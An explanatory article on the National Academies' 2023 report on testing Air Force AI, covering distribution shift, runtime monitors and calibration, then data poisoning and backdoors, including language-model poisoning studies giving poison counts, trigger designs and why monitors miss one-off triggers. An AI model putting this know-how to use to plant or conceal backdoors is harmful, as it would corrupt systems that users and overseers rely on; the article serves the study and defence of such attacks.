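# The National Academies' 2023 report on testing Air Force AI: robustness, adversarial attacks and data

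## The report, its evidence and the terms it uses

Test and evaluation produces evidence on whether a military system works, is safe and suits its mission. The US Air Force developed its methods on aircraft and missiles over about seventy years. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, published by the National Academies in September 2023, examines whether those methods still work for systems that include artificial intelligence. The Academies are private institutions that advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine. Their report covers the Department of the Air Force, which contains the Air Force and the Space Force.

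Much of the report is about management, such as budgets, training and who should be in charge. The rest is technical and covers how an AI component can fail. An AI component is the part of a larger system that runs a trained model, such as an object detector inside a targeting system. It can fail because its inputs are unlike anything in its training data, because the training data is bad, or because an enemy interferes with it.

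### Who wrote it, and on what evidence

The request came from the 96th Test Wing and Air Force Materiel Command, and the Department of the Air Force paid for the work. The statement of task, which the National Academies print as an appendix, told the committee to examine how well the Air Force Test Center could test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions and against realistic threats. It set three tasks:

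- compare the testing methods of the Air Force with those of commercial industry
- consider examples of "AI corruption" under operational conditions and under cyberattack
- recommend research that might help to detect and reduce such corruption

The report's sponsor, the 96th Test Wing, belongs to the Air Force Test Center, so it was asking outsiders to inspect its own parent organisation. The National Academies committee wrote in its summary that the department "cannot presently successfully incorporate AI-based solutions". But the committee proposed giving testing more money and authority, which a test organisation has good reason to welcome.

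May Casterline of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the committee. The front matter lists fourteen members, three of whom (Trevor Darrell, Nandi Leslie and Humberto Silva III) served only until December 2022. Most of the others came from universities and technology companies. Two members' affiliations bear on the report's evidence. NVIDIA supplied a briefing and several diagrams that the report relies on for much of its comparison with commercial practice. John "Jack" Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which took over the testing methods of Project Maven, the report's main case study. According to the National Academies' published agendas, the committee held a closed discussion of bias and conflicts of interest at its kickoff meeting in April 2022.

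The committee drew on briefings, a site visit to Eglin Air Force Base, published papers and policy documents, and a workshop in Washington in June 2022. It ran no experiments. The briefers included Air Force test leaders, an official from the Pentagon's operational test office, and two companies that build AI testing tools for the military, Morse Corporation and CalypsoAI. A separate National Academies document, *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), summarises the workshop and dates it 28–30 June, although the agenda lists the same first-day speakers under Monday 27 June.

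These two publications carry different weight. The 2023 report is a consensus study, which means that the whole committee stands behind its findings and the text represents the position of the National Academies. Outside experts reviewed a draft, but they did not see the final version and were not asked to endorse its conclusions. The workshop proceedings record what individual speakers thought. When Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told the workshop that the evaluation of AI systems was broken, he was giving his own opinion.

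Experts can agree on a finding without having measured it. The finding that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI is based on what its own test leaders told the committee. They were well placed to know and had little reason to understate their readiness, so the finding seems reliable. Other statements in the report are forecasts or engineering judgement, and readers have to check the footnotes to see which of them are based on published experiments.

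### How little AI there was to test

The committee had very little existing practice to study. It took its numbers from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the Department of the Air Force had funded 80 AI projects by April 2021. Research and development money paid for 74 of them and procurement money for six. The inventory, as the National Academies reproduce it, also lists 232 Army projects and 215 Navy projects. It excludes classified projects and those paid for with operations and maintenance funds.

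As far as the committee knew, no major acquisition programme had used modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations. A footnote adds that the committee was unaware of any classified programmes with AI in them, which does not mean that there were none. Existing uses were mostly experimental. In 2020 an algorithm controlled the sensors and navigation systems of a U-2 spy plane on a training flight while the pilot flew the aircraft. In a DARPA contest the same year, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. According to the National Academies proceedings, Dave Coppler of the 46th Test Squadron told the workshop that the squadron did not want to add AI behaviour to its simulated aircraft until the real F-15Es, F-22s and F-35s had some.

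The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had also published no formal department-wide instructions for testing AI. Some guidance has appeared since, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The Air Force was not unusually slow. Federal News Network reported that the study committee stressed how common the problem was across federal agencies.

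The National Academies committee excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad rather than specialised competence, from its scope. It named machine learning and large language models as examples of AI, but did not limit its advice to them. Its evidence was narrower. The committee found that the testing tools contractors demonstrated were "very biased toward computer vision perception algorithms". These tools checked a model's accuracy in isolation and did not yet test the whole system around it.

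### How a model is trained, tested and fielded

Developers begin by choosing a task and collecting examples of it. For an object detector, the examples are images, often millions of them, in which people have marked and named the objects. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs fit the labels well. The developers keep some labelled data out of training and use it as a test set to measure, for instance, precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the real objects that it finds).

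If the scores are good enough, engineers install the model in a larger system, where it runs on new data and someone has to monitor its performance. When its performance differs from the test results, engineers usually collect examples of the new conditions and retrain it. The National Academies committee says testers must evaluate the retrained version before it goes back into service. This cycle continues for as long as the model is in use.

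The National Academies committee writes in one chapter that most current AI models do not learn by themselves once deployed, although the report's summary lists continual learning in the field among the things that set AI apart from older systems. A model's weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it, and a fixed network processes its input deterministically. The uncertainty comes from the input, with its sensor noise, gaps and weather, and from the lack of a good theory of how the model will respond to them. Chad Bieber, who worked on AI testing in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said at the workshop that the algorithms that reached that office also did not change once they were delivered and deployed.

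The more careful account is better for testers. If a model changed with every image, a test result would start to go out of date as soon as testers recorded it. With fixed weights, testers have a definite version to test each time, and the difficulty is how often a new version arrives.

### Developmental and operational testing

The Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification and contract. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can carry out the mission with it in conditions as close as possible to combat. A radar might meet every figure in its specification and still fail operational testing because crews cannot work it under pressure.

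The stages run in order and, for aircraft, do not overlap. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. A system that passes both goes to the field, where the service first declares an initial operating capability, meaning that a normal unit can use the system effectively. Full operational capability may come several years later and, according to the National Academies, marks the completion of the system's testing and development.

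Testing is never complete for a model that needs retraining. The committee illustrates this by following an imaginary AI capability through the existing process. It assumes favourable conditions, in which the integration works, the data are collected and labelled, the requirements are sensible, and both test communities have the equipment they need. The capability passes and goes to an operational unit. The unit then has to monitor the model, retrain it when conditions change and certify the new version, but it has neither the infrastructure nor the trained people to do so. Sending every problem back to a central laboratory would not fully solve this, because forward units in a conflict may lack the fast data links that commercial retraining systems assume.

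The boundary between the stages also blurs. If an operational test shows that a detector misses vehicles in snow, the obvious fix is to add pictures of snow and retrain it. That is development work, but the best pictures may come from the unit running the test. For reasons like these, the committee formally finds that AI capabilities lack a clear distinction between the developmental and operational phases.

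The argument is necessarily a thought experiment, because no major programme had yet taken AI through the process and failed. It makes a strong case against testing only once. It does less to show that the distinction between testing whether a system meets its specification and testing whether a crew can fight with it is obsolete, and the committee's own proposals keep the two separate. For systems that perform safety-critical or mission-critical work, the committee agrees with the operational test office that every substantial update needs a new operational test before fielding. It calls this a "mini-OT" and suggests that testers could run it in a simulation or on a digital twin, a software replica of the real system.

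Coppler's Air Force squadron already checked that upgrades to conventional systems did not break what had worked before. The main difference with AI is that updates come faster. New data alone can also change how an AI system behaves.

Jane Pinelis, then the chief of AI assurance at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, described to the workshop a more gradual sequence of tests. Her office first tested a vendor's model on reserved data in the laboratory, then inside the system it was meant to join, then with a human operator, and finally in an operational test. Pinelis favoured many small tests in varied settings over one large test at the end. Asked about progress in merging developmental and operational testing, she said that people had discussed integrated testing for a long time but had not yet implemented it, according to the summary in the National Academies proceedings.

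### Project Maven

The committee's best evidence that repeated testing can work comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to speed up the analysis of drone video. Maven bought computer vision algorithms from commercial vendors, had them trained on military data, and fielded the resulting models as additions to existing intelligence systems. The Pentagon had no handbook for testing such models, so the team borrowed methods from companies and universities. Vendors supplied their own test results, and Maven then ran its own tests on data the vendors had never seen. Pinelis led both the developmental and the operational testing.

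The models had no formal written performance requirements. According to the National Academies, acceptance therefore depended on whether the Maven team and the users agreed that a model did well enough in operational conditions, compared with how the work had gone before AI. This approach is quick and keeps users involved, but it leaves no fixed standard that an outsider could check.

The report describes in detail an episode from 2019 to 2020 in which a new version of a fielded model scored worse than its predecessor, although every earlier update had improved the scores. More test data did not change the result. The users needed the update at once, but the team chose to hold it back until someone could explain the drop, rather than blame its own tests and release the model. The vendor, it turned out, had lost several key data scientists within a few months, and their replacements, who knew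 the model less well, had sent out a version without enough testing. After more work and retraining, the model passed and went into service.

The National Academies committee concludes that the government should check vendors' results itself or through a disinterested third party, and the story supports that well. But it is a single case, reported without scores, so the size of the drop is unknown. The fault was also easy to detect because it showed up on the held-out test set. A model that learned a hidden behaviour from poisoned data, or that fails only in conditions missing from the test data, could have passed the same tests.

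### What counts as AI corruption

The committee's second task was to give examples of AI corruption, a term that had no standard definition, so the committee had to write one. Its definition covers any "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of an AI-enabled system's software, hardware or data that causes the system to give missing, inaccurate or misleading results, to become unusable or work less well, or to reveal hidden information that went into training or configuring the AI component.

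The National Academies committee uses "manipulation" to cover accidental and natural causes as well as deliberate attacks. Its list of causes includes a break-in on the server that runs the model, a hardware fault, and heavy rain or fog that distorts what a sensor picks up. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, and the definition covers fog only because the committee says so in the explanation that follows it.

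At the workshop, Nathan VanHoudnos of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon, had defined AI corruption much more briefly, as "a decrease in a quality attribute of an AI system". A quality attribute is any property that the owners care about, such as accuracy, speed or the secrecy of the training data. The committee's text also includes a decrease in quality attributes, but treats it as the result of corruption and adds the causes.

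The two definitions apply differently to the Maven update. VanHoudnos's definition clearly covers it, because the model's accuracy fell. The committee's definition covers it only if a poorly prepared new version counts as unintentional manipulation of software, which is a possible but strained reading. VanHoudnos's shorter definition is easier to test against, because a tester can measure a fall in recall without knowing the cause. Its weakness is that it covers nearly every way a model can get worse, including bad workmanship. The committee's definition keeps some connection to a cause, and it explicitly includes leaks of training data, even if the model's answers are as good as before.

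This breadth creates a practical problem for the Air Force. Fog and an enemy's decoy may lower a detector's score by the same amount, yet they need different remedies. More training images of fog can help with fog, but keeping an intruder away from the training data calls for tighter control over who can reach the network.

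## Brittleness, distribution shift and the limits of test data

Fog, snow and dirt can make a model fail even without enemy action. The patterns a model learns in training are reliable only for inputs that resemble its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, the chapter on these failures in the National Academies' 2023 report, gives several examples. The committee writes that a model trained without any data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather. The data can also shift when landscapes in satellite images change over time, when dirt builds up on a sensor, or when the sensor's software is updated.

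Some of these changes are easier for testers to foresee than others. They can easily check whether a training set includes winter images. A build-up of dirt is harder to catch, because each day's images look much like the previous day's, so accuracy can fall a long way before anybody notices. A software update happens at a known time, but the people who install it may not realise that it matters. If the new software removes noise from the picture, a person would probably find the images better, but a detector that had relied on the old texture might start to miss vehicles.

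The committee's statement about freezing weather is too strong as a general rule. A detector trained on summer images may still find a truck on a cleared runway in January, but its developers have no evidence either way.

The extreme case of distribution shift is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data. The National Academies committee writes that AI models "cannot robustly detect" such inputs. An ordinary classifier has to choose among the labels it was built with, so it will give a new type of vehicle one of those labels, sometimes with a high confidence score. The committee cites no measurement for its claim. Its example in the same passage is a stop sign that a classifier mistook for a speed limit sign after researchers had deliberately altered it. This is evidence that small changes can matter, but it doesn't show how often they occur naturally.

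In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense uses "brittleness" to mean sharp changes in a model's output after very small changes in its input. Brittleness makes tests hard to repeat, because testers may not be able to reproduce the original conditions exactly enough to give the model the same input.

### What a held-out test set measures

Let P be the probability distribution that the training data came from, and Q the distribution of the data in operation. Each draw is an input x with its correct label y. The expected error of a model f under P is the probability that it gets a random draw from P wrong:

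R_P(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P

R_Q(f) is the same quantity with (x, y) drawn from Q, and the Air Force needs to know R_Q. Developers commonly reserve 10 to 30 percent of their data for the held-out test set, according to the Department of Defense, so the model's score on it estimates R_P. Developers can use this score to check whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but they can't use it to measure how far P is from Q.

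If a detector's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on 3,000 independent held-out images is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Testers who see no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. This bound applies only to images drawn from P, and only if the images are independent. Three thousand consecutive frames of drone video show the same few scenes repeatedly, so they would justify a much weaker claim.

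The detector then goes to a unit where 10% of the images show snow, which the test set did not contain, and it gets 40% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is therefore at least 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. That is forty times the limit the testers calculated, even though their statistics were correct. A detector with a perfect score on images without snow could have any error rate on snow, so based on the test alone, R_Q could be anything from zero to just over 10%. More test images from P would barely narrow that range.

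Testers could measure the error rate on snow by testing it separately. If they found no errors in 300 snow images, they could put the rate below about 1%. But covering every combination of conditions this way would take many more images. Five factors, such as weather, terrain, season, altitude and sensor type, with four settings each, make 1,024 combinations, which would require more than 300,000 images at 300 per combination. Thomas Strat of the drone maker DZYNE Technologies described a smaller version of the problem at the committee's 2022 workshop. According to the National Academies proceedings, he said that an algorithm for identifying buildings in overhead images will not be equally accurate across a whole city, because factors such as tree height can affect it.

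Simulation can supply some of the missing images, but simulated snow comes from a third distribution, which may differ from both P and Q. The Department of Defense warns that models can be sensitive to features of the data that people would consider irrelevant, so a simulator may leave out a feature that causes a model to fail. The department suggests comparing synthetic data with real data using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways a dataset varies. If the two sets vary in very different ways, the synthetic data probably have a flaw.

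### Testing on altered data

Olivia Brown of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, told the workshop that deployed systems often did much worse than testing had predicted, according to the National Academies proceedings. Users then lost trust, and the system went offline for redesign. As an example of a natural weakness, she said a model trained on upright chairs might do far worse on a chair that had tipped over. The proceedings contain no figures or names of failed systems, so her account supports the reasoning about P and Q but doesn't show how large the gap between test and field performance usually is.

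Brown recommends that developers first ask operators where the system will work and what will vary there. Developers should then test the model on perturbed data, meaning data altered to imitate those variations, and train it to do better on such data. In effect, this replaces P with a wider distribution that should cover more of Q.

The National Academies committee defines robustness as the ability to meet mission requirements when the operating environment varies. It wants testers to measure this by deliberately changing the weather, background or noise beyond what the model was trained for, and compares this to stress testing hardware to find its performance limits.

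The method covers only the variations that somebody thought to include. A model that does well on blurred and darkened images may still fail in snow, which hides the edges of roads and changes the outlines of vehicles. Thomas Longstaff, the committee's co-chair, asked whether the Air Force could write a requirement for robustness and then test against it. Brown had no definite answer, though she thought setting the requirements was very important.

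Any claim of robustness therefore needs to state the conditions under which it holds. At the workshop, Ed Zelnio of the Air Force Research Laboratory recommended something similar, an "expectation management agreement" that specifies the operating conditions in which users can expect a system to work.

### Between two tested conditions

According to the National Academies proceedings, Chad Bieber of the Pentagon's AI office told the workshop that the problem unique to AI was that nobody understood its performance well enough to predict behaviour between two tested points, much less outside the tested area. He did not think the biggest problem was having too many conditions to test, a common complaint among testers of AI.

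Aircraft testing depends on that kind of prediction. If an aircraft handles well at 20,000 and 30,000 feet, engineers can usually assume it will handle well at 25,000. They also know where the assumption fails, such as near the speed of sound. Like Bieber, the Department of Defense guidebook states that machine learning has no comparable theory. Bad results may be scattered throughout the range of conditions rather than concentrated at its edges. Standard statistical test plans measure a limited number of points and interpolate between them, so they tend to make a model look more predictable than it is.

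Bieber's point applies more strongly to single outputs than to averages. A detector's average recall in moderate fog will probably fall between its averages in light and heavy fog, but that is little help in predicting how it will handle a particular image. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Traditional test plans may be enough for the average, but for the worst case the department recommends an automated search that uses each result to choose the next test.

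Mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling, but so far only for small models. The guidebook's example is Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than the networks in large language models.

### Why a second network adds less safety than it seems

Engineers often back up an unreliable part with a second one. Suppose two neural networks each fail on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both networks fail on only 1 input in 1,000,000. In general, two independent failure rates of 10⁻ⁿ multiply to 10⁻²ⁿ.

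If a tenth of each network's failures come from a cause that affects both, they fail together on a tenth of 1 in 1,000 inputs, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as it would be if their failures were independent. The other nine tenths of the failures add little to this rate, because they coincide on fewer than one in a million inputs.

When two neural networks fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The networks may have learned from the same images, with the same labelling mistakes and the same lack of snowy scenes, and they may share a camera. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, the chapter of the National Academies' 2023 report that compares Air Force and commercial methods, draws on a briefing by NVIDIA's self-driving car team and concludes that no known technology can analyse the common-cause failures of deep neural networks. Their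 combined failure rate is therefore hard to quantify, even when the networks receive different inputs.

NVIDIA's alternative pairs a neural network with ordinary software that follows written rules. A third program, the arbiter, selects which of the two to use based on the risk. In a car, a rule might apply the brakes whenever radar detects an obstacle within a certain distance, regardless of the network's output from the camera image. People can read and test such rules like any other software, and gaps in the network's training data do not affect them.

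NVIDIA's diagram gives this design a failure rate of 10⁻²ⁿ, but only if engineers have shown that the two parts are diverse, independent and sufficiently free of common causes of failure. A network and a set of rules that both depend on the same dirty camera would not meet that condition. The arbiter also has to pick the right answer when the two disagree. The committee reports no measured failure rates for the design, so the evidence for it is an engineering argument. The design also suits some jobs better than others. Engineers can write a rule about braking distance, but they use neural networks to recognise vehicles because nobody has written good rules for that.

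### Runtime monitors

The National Academies committee describes runtime monitors, which compare a deployed system's output with preset limits and take control if the output goes outside them. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a fuller version called runtime assurance, in which a less capable but more dependable model runs alongside the main one and a decision module chooses between them for each input. The module might check whether the input or the output lies outside the range that occurred in training, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the answer.

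Output limits suit a flight controller, because a dangerously steep bank is wrong whatever caused it. They help much less with an object detector, because "Tank, 93% confidence" is an ordinary output whether or not the object is a tank. The monitor has to examine the input instead, and recognising unfamiliar data is difficult. Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's AI office told the workshop that her office's tests approached this partly by calculating how far a data point lay from everything in the model's training data.

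An imperfect input check can still help, but its usefulness depends heavily on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. For example, a monitor might flag 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar because they show snow, the monitor gives 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones. If only 10 are unfamiliar, it gives 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, and the operators will soon ignore its alarms.

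Slow changes, such as dirt building up on a lens, may be invisible in any one image but show up when software compares a month of images with the training set. This comparison needs no labels, so a unit can run it in the field. It shows only that the data have changed, so someone still has to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

Designers have to plan for monitoring early. Bieber warned the workshop that engineers cannot add instruments to an AI system later, because doing so might change how the software operates. The Department of Defense wants testers to verify that the monitor detects unreliable outputs in real time, that the system switches to its backup quickly enough, and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, testers also have to consider that person's fatigue and reaction time.

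### Models that report their own uncertainty

The committee also wants Air Force models to include measures of their uncertainty, and lists this among its promising areas of research. It asks testers to document these measures well enough for people to use them in operations. Where that is not possible, it would accept external monitors.

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though not very accurate. Another model could be right 90% of the time and still be badly calibrated because it gives every answer 99% confidence.

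Calibration also depends on the distribution. The detector in the earlier example might be well calibrated under P and still report 95% confidence on snow images, even though it gets only 60% of them right. Unless testers check calibration on data like those in operation, the scores may be least reliable in the conditions where operators most need them.

The National Academies report misreads two graphs from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The committee cites them when it warns that "guardrails" can make large language models less accurate, and says the guardrails led to "a significant reduction in the correctness of the results". The graphs actually compare GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with the share of those answers that were correct. One graph shows this before post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and decline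 some requests, and the other shows it afterwards.

GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. Its accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI reported average scores of 73.7% before and 74.0% after on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams.

"Guardrails" is also a misleading name for post-training in a passage about monitors. Post-training changes a model's weights, whereas a runtime monitor works outside the model without changing them, so the graphs are not evidence against monitors. They do support the narrower warning that retraining a model for one purpose can make its confidence scores less reliable. Testers should therefore measure calibration again for every new version.

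### Official guidance since 2023

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Pentagon's operational test office, has since filled much of the gap in guidance that the committee found. It took effect on 9 December 2024.

The manual addresses the difference between P and Q. It allows ordinary test datasets to come from the same population as the training data, and developers may see them. But it requires independent test datasets, which testers keep from the developers. These must represent operational conditions and include out-of-distribution samples, to show whether the model is robust to changing conditions. Test organisations must also make it possible to detect data drift promptly, and each programme's test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes that may require new tests.

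The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data resemble both the training data and the real operating environment, but it sets no pass mark. Each programme has to decide how much snow its test data should include and how many errors it will accept. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover a language model that helps to plan missions.

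The February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing has less force than a manual. According to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what the Department of Defense requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The guidebook contains a long list of questions for test teams, such as whether the data cover the system's operating conditions, whether anyone has measured the model's brittleness, and whether there are plans to track drift. The department says that not every programme will need to answer every question. The Department of Defense (2025) also produced a companion guidebook on autonomous systems, dated September 2025.

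Testers also need access to the developers' data. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in the journal of a testers' association, argues that many test methods from AI research do not suit defence programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. Testers who have never seen the training data cannot tell whether an image is out of distribution. To address this, the manual makes programme managers responsible for giving test organisations access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.

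The Pentagon's operational test office has lost many of the people who would oversee this testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions in the office. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that some officers were now responsible for programmes in areas of warfare they did not know well. GAO also examined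 several reasons why the office had cut the number of programmes on its oversight list in 2025.

GAO's findings are a bad sign for AI testing, although they cover the oversight of weapon programmes in general and do not measure how well the office handles AI. The National Academies committee had already concluded in 2023, before the cuts, that the office lacked the resources and expertise to put AI testing into practice across the department. The armed services' test organisations run the tests and can follow the manual without much help from the Pentagon. But the office approves any exceptions to the manual for the programmes it oversees, and it now has about half as many people to judge whether a test dataset resembles the conditions in which a system will fight.

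## Poisoned training data, backdoors and data management

A test dataset that closely resembles operational conditions can still mislead testers if an enemy has tampered with the data. Data poisoning means changing training data so that the model learns something that serves the attacker, and it does not require access to the finished model. The National Academies committee points out that an enemy can do this during the first training and at every retraining.

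### Where an enemy can interfere

Developers often start with open datasets. The committee warns that tampering with this data can be hard to detect and can compromise the finished system, even if developers add their own mission data. Foundation models, which companies train on huge amounts of internet material, carry the same risk. *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), the National Academies' chapter on newer techniques, describes a hypothetical attack in which an enemy posts doctored pictures of jets online so that a commercial model learns to represent jets wrongly. An Air Force classifier built on that model could inherit the fault. The committee calls such attacks "almost impossible to detect", though it cites no measurements.

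A dishonest labeller can also poison the data without altering any images, for example by marking missile launchers as trucks. If this happens before the developers set aside their test data, the test set will contain the same false labels, and a model that classifies launchers as trucks will be scored as correct.

An enemy can poison training data without having access to it, by changing what the cameras record. The committee lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways to poison training data and labels. An army might, for example, park its launchers under civilian truck covers for two years in view of American drones. The sensors would work properly and the files would be authentic, but analysts would label the launchers as trucks and the model would learn from those labels.

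Tampering with test data can keep testers from properly examining an important scenario. A leak is also harmful, even if the enemy changes nothing, because the enemy can look for conditions missing from the data and devise tricks that make the system fail in the field after it has passed developmental and operational testing. Once the system is in use, its operators collect new images for retraining, and the enemy controls much of what those images show.

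### What held-out tests catch and miss

Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. If an attacker scrambles a tenth of the labels, precision and recall will probably fall, and testers will see the drop on a clean held-out test set. Narrower damage is easier to overlook. If launchers make up 1% of the objects in the test set, a model that misses every launcher loses only one percentage point of overall recall, so testers need separate scores for each class.

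A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The 2022 survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* illustrates one with aerial photographs from a public land-use dataset. The attacker adds the trigger to some photographs, gives them false labels and trains a classifier on them together with the unaltered ones. Testing the classifier on held-out photographs without the trigger can't reveal the backdoor.

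The National Academies committee describes backdoor attacks as poisoning the training data "without changing the training labels", but some of these attacks do change the labels. According to *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), early backdoors in image models used false labels and visible triggers, and later "clean-label" methods avoided false labels. Clean-label attacks are harder to find by inspection, because a person who rechecks the labels will find them correct.

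### Why testers cannot try every trigger

The committee calls it intractable to test against all possible triggers. Even a tiny trigger shows why. A patch of 5 by 5 grey pixels has 25 pixels, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of patterns is:

256^25 = 2^200 ≈ 1.6 × 10^60

A computer that tried a billion patterns a second would need about 5 × 10^43 years to try every pattern for a patch of one size in one position. A trigger could also be an object or a colour.

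The count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because patterns that resemble the trigger may also activate the backdoor. If a fraction r of all patterns works, about 3/r random tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one pattern in a million works, that is about three million tries, which is feasible. But testers don't know r, and it may be far smaller than one in a million.

Testers can also use the model's responses to guide the search. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a likely trigger for models that match images with text. For one kind of planted backdoor, the reconstructed triggers worked 95% of the time on average across ten datasets when the method had 1,000 sample images. With 100 images, the average fell to 60%, and on one dataset it was 1%. Testers therefore have better options than trying patches one by one, although a failed search does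 not prove a model is clean.

The committee instead proposes making backdoors hard to plant and then testing the runtime monitor. Testers simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure. However, the committee recommends monitors only for attacks meant to degrade overall performance, which excludes a backdoor that is triggered only once.

Suppose a detector normally misses 5% of vehicles. In 10,000 sightings it will miss about 500, and chance typically shifts that number by about 22 either way. A backdoor that hides one launcher adds a single miss. Nobody could detect that in the average miss rate, even with the correct answer for every sighting, which a unit in the field does not have. To catch a backdoor that is triggered only once, the monitor needs independent evidence about the same scene, such as a radar return from a road that the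 camera model reports as empty. Testers would have to simulate one-off failures too to learn whether a monitor can catch them.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Much of the new evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the largest on over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

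The measure of the attack's effect was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant a noticeable breakdown. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

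Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Souly and colleagues' result makes the attack look much easier, because the attacker's work hardly grows with the dataset.

Planting a backdoor can take more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a language model that operates software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors commonly succeeded only from about 1,000. Again, the share of the data that was poisoned had no consistent effect.

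Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that trigger simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching language. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that companies give a model before release.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that extra clean data can even make poisoning worse. They told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for requests with other names or none, the resulting model answered in German to 72%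 of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

The researchers got a similar result with a small image classifier for handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, mislabelled as 7. After training on these and some correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. The patch fooled the classifier on the digits 0 to 4 in both cases, but the clean images spread the backdoor to digits the attacker had not poisoned.

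The proposed explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can attribute the unwanted behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the behaviour that the trained model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

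Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. Clarke and colleagues treat this as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked alone.

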